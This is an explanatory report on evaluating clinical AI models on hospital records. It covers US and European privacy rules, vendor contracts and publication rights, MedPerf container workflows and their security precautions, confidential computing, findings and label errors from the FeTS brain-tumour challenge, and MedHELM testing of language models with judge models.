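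The same committee was uneasy about how little scrutiny this involves. The exemptions predate large-scale AI research, and the committee concluded that much of this research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people. It also expected most boards to read the rules as barring them from considering harms to groups. A board could therefore approve a sepsis benchmark that reports no results for an ethnic group for which the model performs poorly, so the benchmark committee has to address this in the protocol.

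Other laws can apply even to exempt work. If a model owner plans to use the scores to support an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FDA's rules on ethics review apply. Some states also restrict certain kinds of records, such as HIV tests in California and genetic results in New York.

### Who handles the records

The hospital then needs a list of everyone who will see identifiable information. Under HIPAA, employees count as part of the hospital, as do trainees and volunteers under its direct control. An outside company that handles the records on the hospital's behalf is a business associate and must sign an agreement limiting what it does with them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists data analysis and quality assurance among the services that create this relationship.

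In the sepsis benchmark, the committee receives only a table of scores, and the model owner supplies a package that runs without an outside connection, so neither needs a business associate agreement for this work. The model owner would need one if its engineer logged in to fix a crash and could see patients' data, or if the hospital had to send records to a model on the owner's servers, as it does with many language models. A cloud company that stores the prepared records for the hospital would also need one. SACHRP stresses that outsiders are business associates only if they actually do that kind of work for the hospital, so an academic who wants the data for a study can't get it just by signing an agreement.

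HIPAA's "data aggregation" provision also lets a business associate that works for several hospitals combine their identifiable records to produce analyses for the hospitals' own operations, such as comparing their quality of care. A registry that collects a record for each patient can use this provision, but a benchmark committee that collects only scores has little need for it, provided the scores don't reveal anything about individuals. The provision is poorly suited to a public leaderboard because it covers analyses related to the participating hospitals' operations, and most of a leaderboard's readers may work elsewhere.

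Some projects do need to share patient-level data, and HIPAA offers two less identifiable forms.

- A limited data set leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates. A hospital may share it for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement, according to HHS. Part of the reason for creating this category was that state hospital associations feared losing the data they used to compare hospitals, as official commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* records.
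- De-identified data falls outside HIPAA altogether. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates more precise than a year, and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small and document the reasons.

A hospital doesn't need patients' authorisation to create either form, because doing so counts as health care operations. In the sepsis benchmark, the preparation code could replace each clock time with the hours since arrival, which would remove the dates but still allow the four-hour rule to be applied. Clinical notes are much harder to de-identify because a name or date can appear anywhere in the text.

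#### Local data still needs a lawful purpose

A hospital may need permission to test AI on its records even if the records stay where they are, because HIPAA regulates uses inside the hospital as well as disclosures outside it. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues point out in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) that running a computation after an approval has expired, or for a purpose it did not cover, is unauthorised processing even if the raw data never move.

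Before each evaluation, a hospital needs to check that its ethics approval still covers the work. For example, an ethics board might approve a study of three named sepsis models until the end of June. If the benchmark committee adds a fourth model in May and the hospital runs all four in July, the fourth was never approved and the approval for the other three has expired. Zhang and colleagues built software for federated training that checks such conditions automatically and blocks a site if its approval has lapsed or the information is missing. They installed it at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. For a small benchmark, it would probably be enough for someone to consult a list of approved models, versions, purposes and end dates before each run.

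Keeping records on site limits the damage if data is lost. SACHRP gives the example of ten institutions that pool their records for a joint project, after which one loses a laptop containing the combined data. Unless the institutions had agreed otherwise, the one that lost the laptop would apparently have to notify all the affected patients, including those of the other nine, who may never have heard of it. In federated evaluation, each site holds only its own patients' records.

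### European and UK rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), analysing records on the hospital's own computers counts as processing and needs a legal basis. Health data also needs a second justification from a separate list. Consent is one option, but a public hospital might instead use its public task as the legal basis and the management of health services, or scientific research, as the second justification. National laws add their own conditions. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation*, a European framework for hospitals that build their own AI, lists processes for obtaining patient consent among the things a hospital needs to use its own data. This is more cautious than the GDPR, which does not require consent in every case. A hospital that processes health data on a large scale must also assess the risks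 to patients before it starts.

The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, who decides why and how to process the data. A processor acts on the controller's instructions. The hospital is a controller for the sepsis benchmark, and a contractor that prepares the records for it is normally a processor. The benchmark committee is harder to classify, since it never sees a record but decides which patients to include and what code runs. In a 2024 case about IAB Europe, an advertising industry body that sets rules for how its members handle personal data, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body can be a joint controller without access to the data. A benchmark committee has a different purpose and may have less influence over its members, but the committee would be wise to agree in writing with the hospitals on who is responsible for what.

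#### The European Health Data Space

The European Union adopted the European Health Data Space Regulation in 2025 to make health records easier to reuse, among other aims. It expressly permits access for testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems and medical devices, as part of research that benefits public health or helps ensure the quality and safety of care. No benchmark can use this route yet. These are the main dates for the reuse of data, which European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* sets out together with those for patients' own access:

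| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their health data access bodies and for the Commission to set technical requirements |
| March 2029 | Rules on reuse apply to most data, including electronic health records |
| March 2031 | Rules on reuse extend to the remaining data, such as genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for reuse |

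From 2029, a benchmark committee or model owner will apply to a health data access body, a public authority that decides who may reuse the data. If the body grants a permit, the hospital normally has up to three months to supply the records. The applicant then works in a secure processing environment, a restricted computer system that admits only named users and logs what they do. The records carry codes in place of names, and the applicant gets them only if anonymous data would not serve the purpose. The access body checks that each file contains no personal data before the applicant can download it. A table of scores could pass this check, but predictions for individual patients would have to stay in the secure environment. Anyone who extracts personal data faces a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

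This differs from running the benchmark locally, because the hospital has to hand its records to the access body. The regulation's provision for "trusted health data holders" is closer to local testing. A country may give this status to a hospital that has its own secure environment and the expertise to assess applications. The hospital then recommends whether to grant access and, if the access body approves, provides it on its own system. An applicant can also request only anonymous statistics, without access to the records. It isn't clear whether an access body would run the applicant's AI model to produce them.

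Patients can opt out of reuse at any time without giving a reason, which removes their records from most later test sets. The regulation also requires users to publish their results within 18 months of finishing, although the access body can extend this. A model owner that tested its product this way would therefore have to publish even a poor result. The penalties for failing to publish are weak. It is not among the offences that carry fines, but an access body can revoke a permit and exclude the user for up to five years.

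A hospital that tests a model on its own records for its own purposes does not need to apply for access. It will still rely on the GDPR and national law after 2029.

The UK GDPR works in much the same way, alongside a separate common-law duty to keep patients' information confidential. The National Health Service distinguishes research from clinical audit and service evaluation, and its test also depends largely on whether the aim is generalisable knowledge. The Health Research Authority coordinates ethics committee approval for research. Many UK organisations keep health data in trusted research environments, which resemble the EU's secure environments. Zhang and colleagues note that these restrict software installation, network access and what can be taken out, so a hospital or university may need permission just to load the model.

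### The contract with the model owner

To protect a model that runs on the hospital's computers, the contract usually limits the hospital to running the benchmark, requires it to keep the model confidential and forbids reverse engineering (working out how the model was made in order to copy it). These terms also help protect patients' privacy. As Karargyris and colleagues explain, someone with access to a model can sometimes reconstruct its training data, which may include records of other hospitals' patients. The hospital should have the contract state which version it is testing and rule out any transfer of patient data to the model's owner.

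The clause on publishing results is the hardest to negotiate. Software vendors often restrict this. In the 1980s, the database company Oracle began to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in which its product did badly. Lawyers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. A hospital that already uses a product should check the product's original licence, because a ban there could apply even if the benchmark agreement allows publication.

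A 2020 US federal rule stops makers of certified health record software from restricting most of what customers communicate about its usability, its security and their experience using it. It is less clear how far the rule covers an accuracy score for a prediction model that comes with the software, and it does not cover AI products separate from certified software.

Model owners have good reason to worry about hospitals publishing scores. A hospital might test an old version, read lactate values in the wrong units or use billing codes as labels. In the earlier invented example, that last mistake alone more than halved the positive predictive value. The owner cannot inspect the records to find such a mistake, and competitors could quote the wrong score for years.

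The case for publication is that hospitals choosing a model need to see bad scores as well as good ones. If Epic had been able to block the Michigan study of its original sepsis model, hospitals using the model might have learned much later that it could do worse than Epic had reported. Model owners with a veto will also mostly block low scores, which makes the published scores misleading as a group.

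A right to comment protects the model's owner fairly well and is much better for the public than a veto over publication. The contract could give the owner 30 days to see the score and report errors, and let it publish a response next to the result, but the hospital would decide whether to publish the score. The hospital would correct errors by the same rules for every model. Both sides should sign before the first run, when neither knows the score.

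#### One agreement for everyone

Negotiating each contract separately can take longer than the test. Karargyris and colleagues report that agreements to transfer or use hospital data often take several months or more. For MedPerf, they propose a standard set of terms for all participants. The platform's design fixes most of the technical safeguards in advance, so lawyers don't have to negotiate them, and the agreement can mainly cover basic rules, such as bans on reverse engineering and on extracting training data from a model.

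A standard agreement could greatly reduce the number of contracts. If each of the 41 models in the brain-tumour competition had a different owner, and every owner signed a separate contract with each of the 32 sites, there would be 1,312 contracts. With one standard agreement, the 73 parties would each sign once. But the paper presents faster agreements as an aim and does not measure the time saved. A standard agreement also can't settle everything, since a hospital may have its own liability rules or be subject to state laws that don't apply to others.

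MedPerf still allows results to be vetoed. To protect patients, a site must approve its results before they reach the platform. Model owners can also have a say in whether others see their scores, if the benchmark committee's rules allow it. A committee that wants complete results should make publication a condition of entry and let sites withhold a score only for reasons listed in advance, such as a privacy risk or a failed data check.

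### Who signs off, and what outside bodies expect

Several people in the hospital have to agree before the sepsis benchmark can run. The privacy officer decides how HIPAA applies, and the research office or ethics board confirms whether the project is exempt. Security staff approve the software, and lawyers approve the contract. A senior clinician should confirm that the sepsis labels make medical sense. The group that oversees AI at the hospital should then decide whether to take part, and commit to releasing the results, before anyone has seen a score. That way, whoever checks the final table can concentrate on errors and patient privacy, with less pressure to protect the hospital's or the vendor's reputation.

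*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed AI oversight frameworks and found that most treat validation or evaluation as a core task. In one of them, Parker and colleagues recommend that both third parties and the hospital's governance team evaluate AI tools, including on the hospital's internal data. A shared benchmark can provide part of that outside evaluation because neither the hospital nor the vendor wrote the test.

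Professional bodies now expect hospitals to test AI locally. In 2026 the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved a practice parameter (a professional guideline) for AI in medical imaging. It advises facilities to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before using it, monitor its performance afterwards, and define in advance when to stop using it (American College of Radiology, 2026). A facility that implements AI responsibly can earn a quality designation from the college. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* likewise recommends validation on representative local data before deployment and, where needed, a local alert threshold. The sepsis studies support setting thresholds locally, since the same model needed very different ones at Michigan and Emory.

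In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits thousands of US hospitals and other health care organisations, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. They advised hospitals to set up formal oversight, ask vendors how they tested their products and monitor performance after deployment. The guidance was voluntary when issued, so a hospital would not lose its accreditation just for ignoring it, but the Joint Commission's involvement gives hospital managers a reason to take it seriously.

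Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified health record software to give users information about the prediction tools they supply, including how the tools were developed and tested. This information helps a hospital see whether a vendor tested a tool on patients like its own. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed removing this requirement. A hospital should check whether the requirement still applies, and can ask for the same information in its purchase contract either way.

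The FDA is also looking for ways to follow AI devices after hospitals start using them. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, said the agency had contracted ECRI to help develop a method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is seeking hospitals to help build a framework for measuring the devices over time in real clinical settings. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. He did not say whether ECRI planned to use a shared benchmark, which would be one natural way to collect such measurements. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

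These bodies' expectations do not require hospitals to run a shared benchmark or publish the scores, but they make it harder for a hospital to justify buying a model without testing it. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene when a tool fails. For the sepsis model, the hospital should name the person who can raise the threshold or switch off the alerts, and the person who decides when it is safe to turn them back on.

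## Running packaged models inside the hospital

Once everyone has signed off, the hospital has to run other people's software on a computer that holds patient records. This software usually comes in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, such as code libraries and settings, so that it works the same way on different computers. MedPerf, the platform behind the brain-tumour competition, uses containers for every stage of a benchmark. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium best known for tests of computing speed, develops MedPerf.

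### The MedPerf workflow

On MedPerf, the sepsis benchmark would go through six steps.

1. The benchmark committee registers three containers. One prepares the data, one holds a reference model and one computes the scores. A MedPerf administrator approves the benchmark before other users can join.
2. Model owners package their models in the same way and apply to take part. MedPerf's software first runs each model on the benchmark's sample data to see whether it works. The committee then decides whether to admit it.
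3. The hospital runs the data preparation container on its own records, labels the cases and registers the dataset. Registration sends the server a description of the dataset, while the dataset itself stays put.
4. The hospital runs a compatibility test, which applies the reference model and the scoring code to the prepared data. If the test works, the committee approves the dataset.
5. The hospital downloads the other models and runs them. Each model writes a prediction for every stay, and the scoring container compares the predictions with the labels and writes a results file.
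6. Someone at the hospital reviews the results file and approves the upload.

RANO's *Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)*, a guide for hospitals in a later brain-tumour study, describes some of the work involved. RANO is an international group that sets standards for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment. When hospital staff mark their dataset as ready, MedPerf computes summary statistics and a hash, which is a short string of characters computed from the data. It shows both to the staff and asks permission to upload them. Changing a single value in the data changes the hash, which helps the committee confirm that every model ran on the same dataset.

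The compatibility test takes five to six minutes per record, or about 10 hours for 100 records. Running the remaining models on the same records takes about 33 hours. Staff then submit each model's result separately and confirm each upload.

The table shows where everything is at the end. It follows the description by Karargyris and colleagues and the RANO guide.

| Item | Where it is |
|---|---|
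| User accounts and the list of benchmarks | MedPerf server |
| Instructions for finding, verifying and running each container | MedPerf server |
| Record of which models ran on which datasets | MedPerf server |
| Hash and summary statistics of the dataset | MedPerf server, once the hospital agrees |
| Scores | MedPerf server, once the hospital agrees |
| The containers | A separate online store, such as Docker Hub |
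| Patient records, labels and predictions for individual patients | The hospital |

The committee used to put every data preparation step into a single container, which MLCommons (2026) says caused some of the difficulties in its past clinical studies. MedPerf is now adding Apache Airflow, an open-source program that runs a series of separate steps and tracks each one. In the sepsis benchmark, staff might then see that the conversion of lactate units had failed and rerun that step without extracting all the records again.

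### Running someone else's code next to patient records

A container can read any data the hospital gives it access to. A malicious one could copy patient records to an outside server or try to reach other hospital systems. An honest mistake is more likely, such as including a code library with a known security hole or writing software that copies patient details into its error log. Hospitals following RANO's guide attach log files when they email for help, so staff should check the logs for patient information first.

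Containers also isolate software less well than separate machines do, because all the containers on a computer share the core of its operating system. Each of the usual precautions leaves some risk.

| Precaution | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the network | The code cannot send records out while it runs | The code could hide data in its output files |
| Scan the container | Staff find known security holes and known malware | Scanners can miss new or well-hidden malicious code |
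| Pin the exact version | The hospital runs the version it approved | The approved version could itself be harmful |
| Limit permissions | The code can read only the benchmark data and write to only one folder | A flaw in the container software could let the code out |

MedPerf needs a network connection to download containers and upload scores, but not to run the models. The hospital can therefore download everything, disconnect the computer, run the models, check the results and only then reconnect. The computer should hold only the benchmark data, so any code that escapes its container has no other records to read.

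Pinning a version means identifying the container by its hash. A name such as "sepsis-model:latest" can point to different software next week, but any change to the container changes its hash. Suppose the hospital's security staff scan a model on Monday and its owner uploads a new version on Tuesday. If the hospital has pinned the hash, it will either run the version its staff scanned or get an error.

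Permissions help keep the scores valid as well as protect privacy. The model's container should receive the inputs but not the labels, since a model that could read the labels could copy them. Only the scoring container needs both the predictions and the labels.

The results file also needs a fixed format, because scores can contain hidden text. Ten scores with 15 decimal places each can hold about 60 characters, enough for a patient's name and date of birth, and a person reading the file would probably not notice. Limiting the scores to three decimal places reduces this to about 12 characters. The committee should also publish the scoring code so that hospitals can inspect it.

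MedPerf asks each hospital to review and approve the models before running them, but few hospitals have staff with time to read the code of dozens of models. The committee can do some of this work once for everyone. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of the brain-tumour competition tested every submission on isolated cloud computers at the German Cancer Research Center, where malicious code could do little damage. They also measured how long each model ran and how much memory it used on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of an AI model's calculations, and set limits on both.

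Before running these tests, the organisers converted the submissions from Docker, the most common container software, to Singularity, because some institutions' IT departments did not allow Docker. Docker normally relies on a background program with full control of the computer, while Singularity runs a container with the permissions of the person who starts it.

### Keeping the model secret from the hospital

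The model owner has the opposite worry, that an administrator at the hospital can copy the model once its container is on the hospital's computer. A contract helps only if the owner finds out. Karargyris and colleagues left this problem to model owners in the 2023 version of MedPerf and planned to add protections later. Encrypting the file is not enough, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the model in its memory to run it, and an administrator can read the memory.

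Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes an industry definition in which the computation takes place in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The processor seals off this part of the computer from all other software, and even the computer's administrator cannot look inside. "Attested" means that the hardware proves which software is running there.

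1. The model owner encrypts the model and the hospital encrypts its prepared records. Each decides which software may receive its decryption key.
2. The processor starts the sealed environment, computes a hash of the software in it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. It releases the decryption keys only if the two match.
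4. The software decrypts the model and the records inside the sealed environment, runs the test and releases the scores.

In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that works this way. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), the hospital cannot see the model's code, other participants cannot see the hospital's records, and Google can see neither. The system uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, both of which have built-in support for confidential computing. Brain-tumour researchers are already using it with private MRI scans from several countries. That month, Google DeepMind (2026) also described using the same Google technology to let outside evaluators test its Gemini models without seeing the models or showing Google their test questions.

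This protects the model owner well, but the hospital has to send its encrypted records to Google's data centre. A hospital that chose a local benchmark to keep its records on its own computers might not accept this. In the United States, the hospital would also need a business associate agreement with Google, because federal health officials require one even when a cloud company holds only encrypted records and has no key.

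The hospital can avoid this by running the sealed environment on its own computers. NVIDIA's *Scope* describes a design in which the model's owner delivers it in encrypted form to the customer's systems. The customer cannot read the model, and the owner cannot see the customer's data or the outputs without permission. The hospital would have to buy recent processors and GPUs that support confidential computing, and find staff who can set them up correctly. A mistake in the setup can undo much of the protection. For example, an administrator of Kubernetes, a common program for managing containers, may be able to read the contents of a sealed environment unless the system specifically prevents it.

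Another weakness is that the hospital has physical access to a computer in its own building. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the computer's memory. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but the owner of a very valuable model might prefer a cloud company's guarded data centre.

Attestation shows that the approved software is running, but that software may still be harmful. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* advises that code handling a customer's data may still need a source code review or an outside audit. Confidential computing also makes problems harder to investigate. The design in NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* blocks all logins to the sealed machine, so hospital staff could not watch a model run or inspect the machine after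 a crash. An independent auditor could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash, and the hospital could then release its records only to code that matches the hash.

The same technology could enforce the hospital's permissions. MLCommons proposes writing a dataset's rules of use into a program that runs in a sealed environment and checks those rules before each task. The program could block a run if the ethics approval had expired or did not cover the model.

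### The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge

The best evidence of how this works at scale comes from the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, which Zenk and colleagues describe. The first part of the challenge concerned federated training, and the second tested finished models that outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The second part ran 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents, and 24 of those institutions had supplied no training data.

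Only five of the 41 models were new entries. The other 36 came from a 2021 competition that had used the same training images, and the organisers converted those models to the new format.

Each model outlined three overlapping regions: the whole tumour with the swelling around it, the tumour core, and the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye. The main metric was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If a radiologist outlines 40 ml of tumour, the model outlines 50 ml, and 36 ml is in both, the Dice score is 2 × 36 / (40 + 50), or 0.80.

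A model can get a high Dice score despite making an error that matters to the patient. If the radiologist marks a 40 ml tumour and a separate 0.5 ml spot, and the model outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the spot, it still scores 0.99. The organisers therefore also measured the distance between the borders of the model's outline and the radiologist's, which is more sensitive to local errors.

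#### Differences between models and between institutions

Most models did well at many of the institutions. The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. For comparison, experts' outlines of the same tumour match each other with an average Dice score of about 0.83.

The best models had similar scores at any one institution, but scores differed much more between institutions. At least four institutions had noticeably lower scores, mostly for the tumour core and the part that brightens with dye. The declines in average score were moderate, but a hospital choosing among the top few models would learn more from testing one of them on its own scans than from their overall ranking. The differences between institutions could come from the patients, the scanners or the labels, and separating these causes takes further analysis.

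Mitchell reports a wider gap in the more recent FeTS work, where a model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. He doesn't define accuracy or name the model, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Dice scores.

Even the top-ranked model failed badly on some cases, including at institutions that had contributed to its training data. Zenk and colleagues found recurring errors in the low-scoring scans they reviewed. The models labelled bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour, missed small bright spots separate from the main tumour, and marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue. A doctor can't see these failures in a median score of 0.9, so a benchmark should also report how many cases fall below a minimum score.

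The researchers could examine only the scans that the organisers held centrally. When a model scored poorly on a scan at any other institution, they could not view the scan and had little information about the patient or scanner. They list this as a limitation of their analysis, because they could see where the models failed but often not why.

The best three new entries ranked seventh, eighth and ninth, behind six older models. Only one of the five teams had designed its model specifically to handle differences between hospitals. That model, which adjusted some of its internal settings to each new scan, came ninth. One such entry was too few to show whether the general approach works.

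#### Getting the models to run

The setup took several weeks. The organisers began with a few institutions and collected the problems they found. They then tested the installation at every institution, first with a reference model on sample cases and then on the institution's own data. Many problems still arose because the institutions' computers were so different. The organisers had to fix them remotely through log files, emails and video calls, and spent much of the time waiting for replies.

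GPUs were a particular problem. Several institutions reported that some of the converted 2021 models did not work with their GPUs, while new entries built on the organisers' recommended standard container base ran everywhere. Because of technical problems, five institutions ran only some of the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking because too many results were missing. A committee can avoid some of these problems by asking each site which GPUs it has before model owners start packaging, and by testing every container on each type of GPU.

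Missing results can also distort a comparison. Suppose one model fails to run at the two hospitals with the hardest cases. If the committee averages the scores it has, that model will look better than an equally good one that ran everywhere. Leaving out those two hospitals for every model makes the comparison fairer but removes their patients from the results.

Computing time was much less of an obstacle. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single GPU, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient. At that speed, one GPU would need about 94 days for all 2,625 cases, but the institutions worked in parallel, with an average of 82 cases each. The RANO guide allows several times as long per record, so a committee should measure running time on typical hospital equipment before setting a deadline.

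The software has improved since then. In the original MedPerf study, users complained of thin documentation and error messages with too little detail. MedPerf has since added a web browser interface, and MLCommons reports that seven sites in North America and Europe used it to run an evaluation on 1,568 brain scans. Evan Calabrese, who led the study, said the sites needed no live support and had no significant delays. This account is encouraging, but it comes from the software's developers, and seven sites are easier to coordinate than 32.

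The evaluation was part of FeTS 2.0, a larger study of patients who have already had treatment. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined, according to MLCommons. A network that has already installed the software can run its next benchmark with much less work, although Zenk and colleagues warn that changes in staff, hardware or software at a site can break a working setup.

#### One label in ten was badly wrong

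After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share their reference labels with the organisers. One organiser reviewed the labels for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). The typical institution had about five. Some outlines were empty, noisy or badly drawn, and some scans were duplicates or had errors from earlier processing. In 43 cases, the label marked blood as the part of the tumour that brightens with dye, probably because blood also looks bright on that scan.

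Another 46 cases had parts of the tumour core that are hard to tell apart from the surrounding swelling. Two careful radiologists could outline those parts differently, so the organiser did not count such differences as errors.

Zenk and colleagues removed the 125 cases from the final analysis, and the results did not change significantly. They suggest this may be because the training labels contained some of the same errors. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour will score well on cases where the test label contains the same error.

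The way the hospitals made their labels could have a similar effect. At many hospitals, radiologists corrected outlines drawn by a combination of three earlier AI models. This saves a lot of time, but a busy radiologist may leave a doubtful border where the software put it. Models similar to those three would then score higher than they should.

The errors were found only because these institutions could share data afterwards. More than half of the test cases were not checked this way, and their labels could be better or worse. In a benchmark where no hospital can share data, a committee would see only the scores. If a site reported a low Dice score, the committee could not tell whether the model or the labels were poor. A normal score would not prove that the labels were right either.

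#### Checking the cases with the worst scores

The study suggests a partial remedy that doesn't require sharing data. The researchers sorted the cases by the Dice score of the model that won the 2021 competition. The lowest-scoring 20%, or about 240 of the 1,201 audited cases, contained 54.4% of the major label errors.

| | Lowest-scoring 20% | Other 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 240 | 961 | 1,201 |
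| Major label errors | 68 | 57 | 125 |
| Share with a major error | 28% | 6% | 10% |

A radiologist who checked 240 cases at random would expect to find about 25 errors. Checking the 240 lowest-scoring cases instead would find almost three times as many. The hospital can do this itself. The committee's code lists the lowest-scoring cases, a radiologist at the hospital reviews them, and the hospital reports only how many it checked and how many labels were wrong.

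This method mainly finds label errors that lower a model's score. If the label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, the case scores well and nobody reviews it. Correcting only the low-scoring cases can therefore make the models look better than they are. It can also favour the model the hospital used to sort the cases, so the committee should use one that is not in the competition.

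Each hospital should also check a random sample of labels, which gives a fair estimate of how many are wrong overall. If 10 labels out of 100 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 17%. The reviewers should not see the models' outlines or know which cases came from the random sample. The hospital should then report the scores before and after the corrections.

The sepsis benchmark has no Dice score, but the hospital could sort its stays by how strongly the model disagrees with the label. A doctor might review the 50 stays labelled "no sepsis" with the highest predicted risk, the 50 labelled "sepsis" with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random. At 15 minutes per chart, this would take 50 hours.

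To do this, the hospital needs the results for individual patients. With ordinary containers, these results are already on the hospital's own computer. With confidential computing, the hospital gets them only if the software releases them from the sealed environment. A model owner may object to this because someone could use a large number of predictions to train an imitation of the model. The contract could let the hospital receive a list of the cases to review without the predictions.

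## Running language models on clinical notes

A hospital that tests a sepsis model in a container knows exactly which version it ran, and the records never leave its computers. It may have neither assurance with a large language model, because many of these models run only on the vendor's servers. To test one of those, the hospital has to send patients' notes to the vendor, which can also change the model without notice. Large language models also answer in free text, which scoring code can't simply compare with a label.

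Vendors often offer dated versions of a model, such as "GPT-4o (2024-05-13)". A site should ask for one and record its name with every score. But vendors eventually retire these versions, so the site may not be able to repeat the test a year later.

### Setting up a test in MedHELM

MedHELM, the Stanford-led suite of medical tests, comes with open-source software that a hospital can use to write and run its own tests. Suppose the committee behind the sepsis benchmark adds a task in which a language model reads the notes from a patient's first four hours and decides whether the doctors suspected an infection. CRFM's *MedHELM*, a guide from the Stanford centre that built the software, sets out the steps for adding such a task.

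1. Write a prompt template. This is a text file with the instructions and a placeholder, such as {note}, for each patient's text.
2. Prepare the dataset file, a table with one row per case. Each row contains the note, the correct answer and the incorrect alternatives.
3. Write a configuration file that gives the location of the first two files, the maximum length of an answer and the metrics. The first metric becomes the main score.
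4. List the models to test and where each one runs.
5. Run the test, first on a handful of cases and then on all of them.
6. Build a local leaderboard, which staff open in a web browser.

The committee can write the prompt template and most of the configuration file once for all sites. Each site then has to supply only its cases and model details.

Small settings can change the scores. The "exact match" metric accepts only an answer identical to the reference answer, so "Yes, probable pneumonia" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "Yes". The guide's example also limits the answer to one token (a word or part of a word), which would cut off a model that writes out its reasoning first.

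The example template includes a patient ID, which the model doesn't need. A hospital can easily leave the ID out, because the model receives only the columns named in the template. The local leaderboard lets staff read individual prompts, which contain patients' notes, so it has to stay inside the hospital.

MedHELM is now also available as a separate package meant to be easier to install. One goal listed on the page for version 0.8.0, released in September 2026, is to make it easier for hospitals to add private datasets.

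### Public questions or the hospital's own notes

People use "local benchmarking" to mean two things. The first is running MedHELM's public questions on a hospital's own installation of a model, which does not test the model on the hospital's records. The second is applying a public task definition (the prompt, answer format and scoring rules) to the hospital's own notes, which does test the model on local records.

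Running the public questions still helps check the installation. If the hospital's copy of a model scores well below the published result on the same questions, the cause is probably a different version or setting. But a good score doesn't show that the model can follow the abbreviations and copied text in that hospital's notes. The model may also have seen the public questions in training, and some are now too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* marks the suite's 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams as saturated, which means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

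*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 benchmarks with three levels of access.

| Access | Benchmarks | Where the data are | Who can reproduce the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 16 | Open websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Anyone |
| Gated | 7 | Research archives such as PhysioNet | People whom the archive has approved |
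| Private | 14 | The organisation that holds the records | Authorised members of that organisation |

The private data include records from Stanford's health system, counselling sessions from India and care plans from Nigeria. Outside researchers can submit a model, which the MedHELM team runs on these data in a secure environment before publishing the score.

The study gives the prompt and metric for all 37 benchmarks, including the private ones. Another hospital can't check Stanford's score for sorting patient referrals because the data is private, but it can run the same task on its own referrals. Its score would be new evidence about the model rather than a replication, because the patients and labels would be different.

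### How judge models grade free text

For tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a discharge summary, MedHELM uses judge models, which are language models that grade another model's answers against a written rubric. In the guide's example, the model writes a discharge summary for the patient in at most 120 words. Each judge scores it from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness, safety, clarity and conciseness. Three judges would produce 15 scores, and the software takes their plain average.

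A plain average can hide a dangerous answer. A summary that gets 0 for safety and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, the same as a summary that gets 4 throughout. A site should also report how many answers fell below a minimum safety score. The software ignores any grade that a judge returns in the wrong format, so the site should report the number of ignored grades too.

The MedHELM study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 as judges, and also tested all three. The judges rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. It was 0.47 between the judges and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. The researchers concluded that judge models can grade free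 text at scale without taking up much of clinicians' time.

The evidence for this is limited. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave more detail in an earlier version of the study, where the 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 was 0.10 to 0.69. They also reported the two sets of answers separately and compared the judges with two automatic measures: ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, and BERTScore, which measures how similar the two are in meaning.

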